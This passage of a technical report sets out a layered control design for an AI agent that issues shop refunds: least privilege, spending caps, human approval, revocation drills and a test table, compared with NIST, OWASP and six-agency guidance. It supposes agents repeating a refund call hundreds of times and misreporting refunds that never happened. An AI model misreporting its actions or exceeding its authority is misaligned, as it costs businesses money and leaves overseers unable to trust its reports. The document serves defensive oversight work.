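An engineering team can build such a design in five steps, starting with a list of the agent's effective authority. The list should include every credential the agent can find, every script it can run, and every account people deliberately connected. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. The team should therefore search everything the agent can read, then check what each credential allows and what the agent's permissions allow in combination.

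The team then removes the permissions that the agent's tasks don't use. Comparing the list with a few months of logs will find most of them, but it may also flag permissions needed for a yearly task, such as closing the accounts. The agent can request temporary access when it needs those.

Next, the team classifies each action by how easily someone can reverse it and how many people or systems it affects. The six agencies would also consider how likely the action is to go wrong. Reading one order affects little, and staff can correct a draft reply. A refund is harder to reverse because the shop can't simply take the money back from the customer's card. One mistaken $49 refund is a minor loss, but an agent that repeats the same call 900 times loses the shop $44,100. Any action that the agent can repeat therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on the size of each action.

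The fourth step is to reserve prompts for decisions a person can judge. A member of staff can look at a photo and decide whether a $180 mirror is broken. A rule should check whether the agent has matched the right account, because it can do so exactly and staff can't tell from a customer number.

The last step is to rehearse revocation. Microsoft recommends practising how to disable an agent, replace its credentials and reverse common mistakes, such as creating tickets in bulk. In the refund shop's rehearsal, an agent on a test account could issue a $1 refund every second until someone cut it off. The engineers would count the refunds that went through after the order to stop. If there were 34, the same delay with $49 refunds would cost $1,666. The exercise should include whoever is on duty at night, because the two minutes in the earlier calculation began when the fault did and so include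 the time it takes someone to notice an alert, find the right page and log in.

### Tests and expected results

The most useful tests bypass the model and send requests directly to the tool server with the agent's credential. A test that includes the model can fail to reveal a missing control, because the model may decline to read another customer's order even when nothing else would have stopped it.

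| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Read an order that isn't attached to an open ticket | The tool server refuses and returns no order data |
| Request a valid $32 refund | The customer receives $32 once |
| Request refunds of $49.99 and $50 | The first goes ahead and the second waits for a person |
| Request an $80 refund when nobody is available to approve it | No payment |
| Get approval for $80, then change the amount to $800 | The final check refuses it, and the new amount needs a new approval |
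| Use the same approval twice | One payment |
| Send two $49 refunds together when the daily total is $441 | One payment, a total of $490, and one alert |
| Restart the host after reaching the cap | The agent stays suspended |
| Revoke the grant with refunds in the queue | No new payments after the agreed delay, including after a restart |
| Have a sub-agent that only checks parcel tracking request a refund | The tool server refuses, and the log identifies both agents |
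| Edit the refund rules or delete a log entry with the agent's credential | The system refuses and alerts a person |

A program can fail some of these tests in subtle ways. In the test with the changed amount, it might correctly refuse $800 but then issue the original $80 without asking again. In UT Austin's design, changing one score in a file of grades for 120 students would void the approval for the whole file.

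The team should check the results in the payment company's records, since the agent might report a refund that never happened or miss one that did. The team should also repeat the tests for each layer with the others switched off in a test environment. If the narrow token always blocks an out-of-scope read, for example, nobody will discover a spelling mistake in the rule behind it.

The team has to measure the classifier's error rates on a collection of good and bad refunds. If the classifier misses none of 300 bad refunds, its true miss rate on refunds of that kind is probably below about 1%. The team should run these cases again whenever the model changes. Rules need retesting when someone edits them or a tool gains a new operation.

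### How official guidance compares

In their joint guidance, the six agencies recommend a similar design, with several overlapping controls, narrow permissions and a fresh authorisation check on every request. They also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

However, they are more cautious than the refund shop about which tasks to give agents, and advise organisations to use them only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. Read strictly, this could rule out an agent that handles customers' payments, but it could also allow one if the narrow tool and the cap make the task low-risk. The guidance doesn't resolve this, and it leaves thresholds such as $50 to each organisation.

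The agencies also rely on people more than NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo do. They want human approval where mistakes could do serious harm, such as system resets, network egress (data leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records. A company that took this literally would show a prompt whenever its agent contacted an outside service. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) went further in August after an incident involving an agent, and advised individuals to have a person review, approve and monitor what their agents do. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that people should approve some actions, but warn that too many requests cause "consent fatigue". They compare it to an attack in which criminals send login notifications until the victim approves one.

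The two positions are compatible if prompts are rare, as they are for the refund shop. Fisher and Galluzzo emphasize separate identities, short-lived tokens and detailed scopes more. They also recommend tokens that work only for a client that can prove it holds a matching secret key. Such tokens would protect the shop if someone copied one, but not if its own agent went wrong, because the agent has the key.

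Advice on second models also differs. The six agencies recommend approval by several AI agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well for those with high stakes. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send high-impact actions to a person however confident the system is, but let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. Neither approach would have stopped the $49 refunds if every model had relied on the same wrong label.

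NIST has not finished its guidance on agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to handle delegation, and how to keep tamper-proof records. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. In November 2026, NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, was still inviting comments on the project's scope through its web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

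NIST also plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls for systems with one agent and with several. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, lists both as proposals and offers an outline only for predictive AI. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a September executive order requires US federal agencies to use for AI.)

OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, gives more engineering-focused advice. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* lists the misuse of legitimate tools among the risks OWASP identifies. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reports that the remedies include least privilege for tools, approval of individual actions, sandboxes and limits on outgoing connections. OWASP also recommends "least agency", or giving an agent no more autonomy than its task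 needs. The refund shop applies this when it lets the agent choose an amount but not a recipient.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines points at which a program can check an agent's actions, so that companies can use the same policies with different agent frameworks. These points include tool calls and the start of a sub-agent, according to NHIMG. ACS is separate from Microsoft's similarly named specification. Hayes, writing for the news site Forkast, says ACS joined OWASP in September 2026 and that OWASP and NIST do not formally coordinate their work. If the standard spreads, the refund shop could keep its rules when it changes frameworks, though it would have to rerun the tests to confirm that the new host tracks the daily total correctly.
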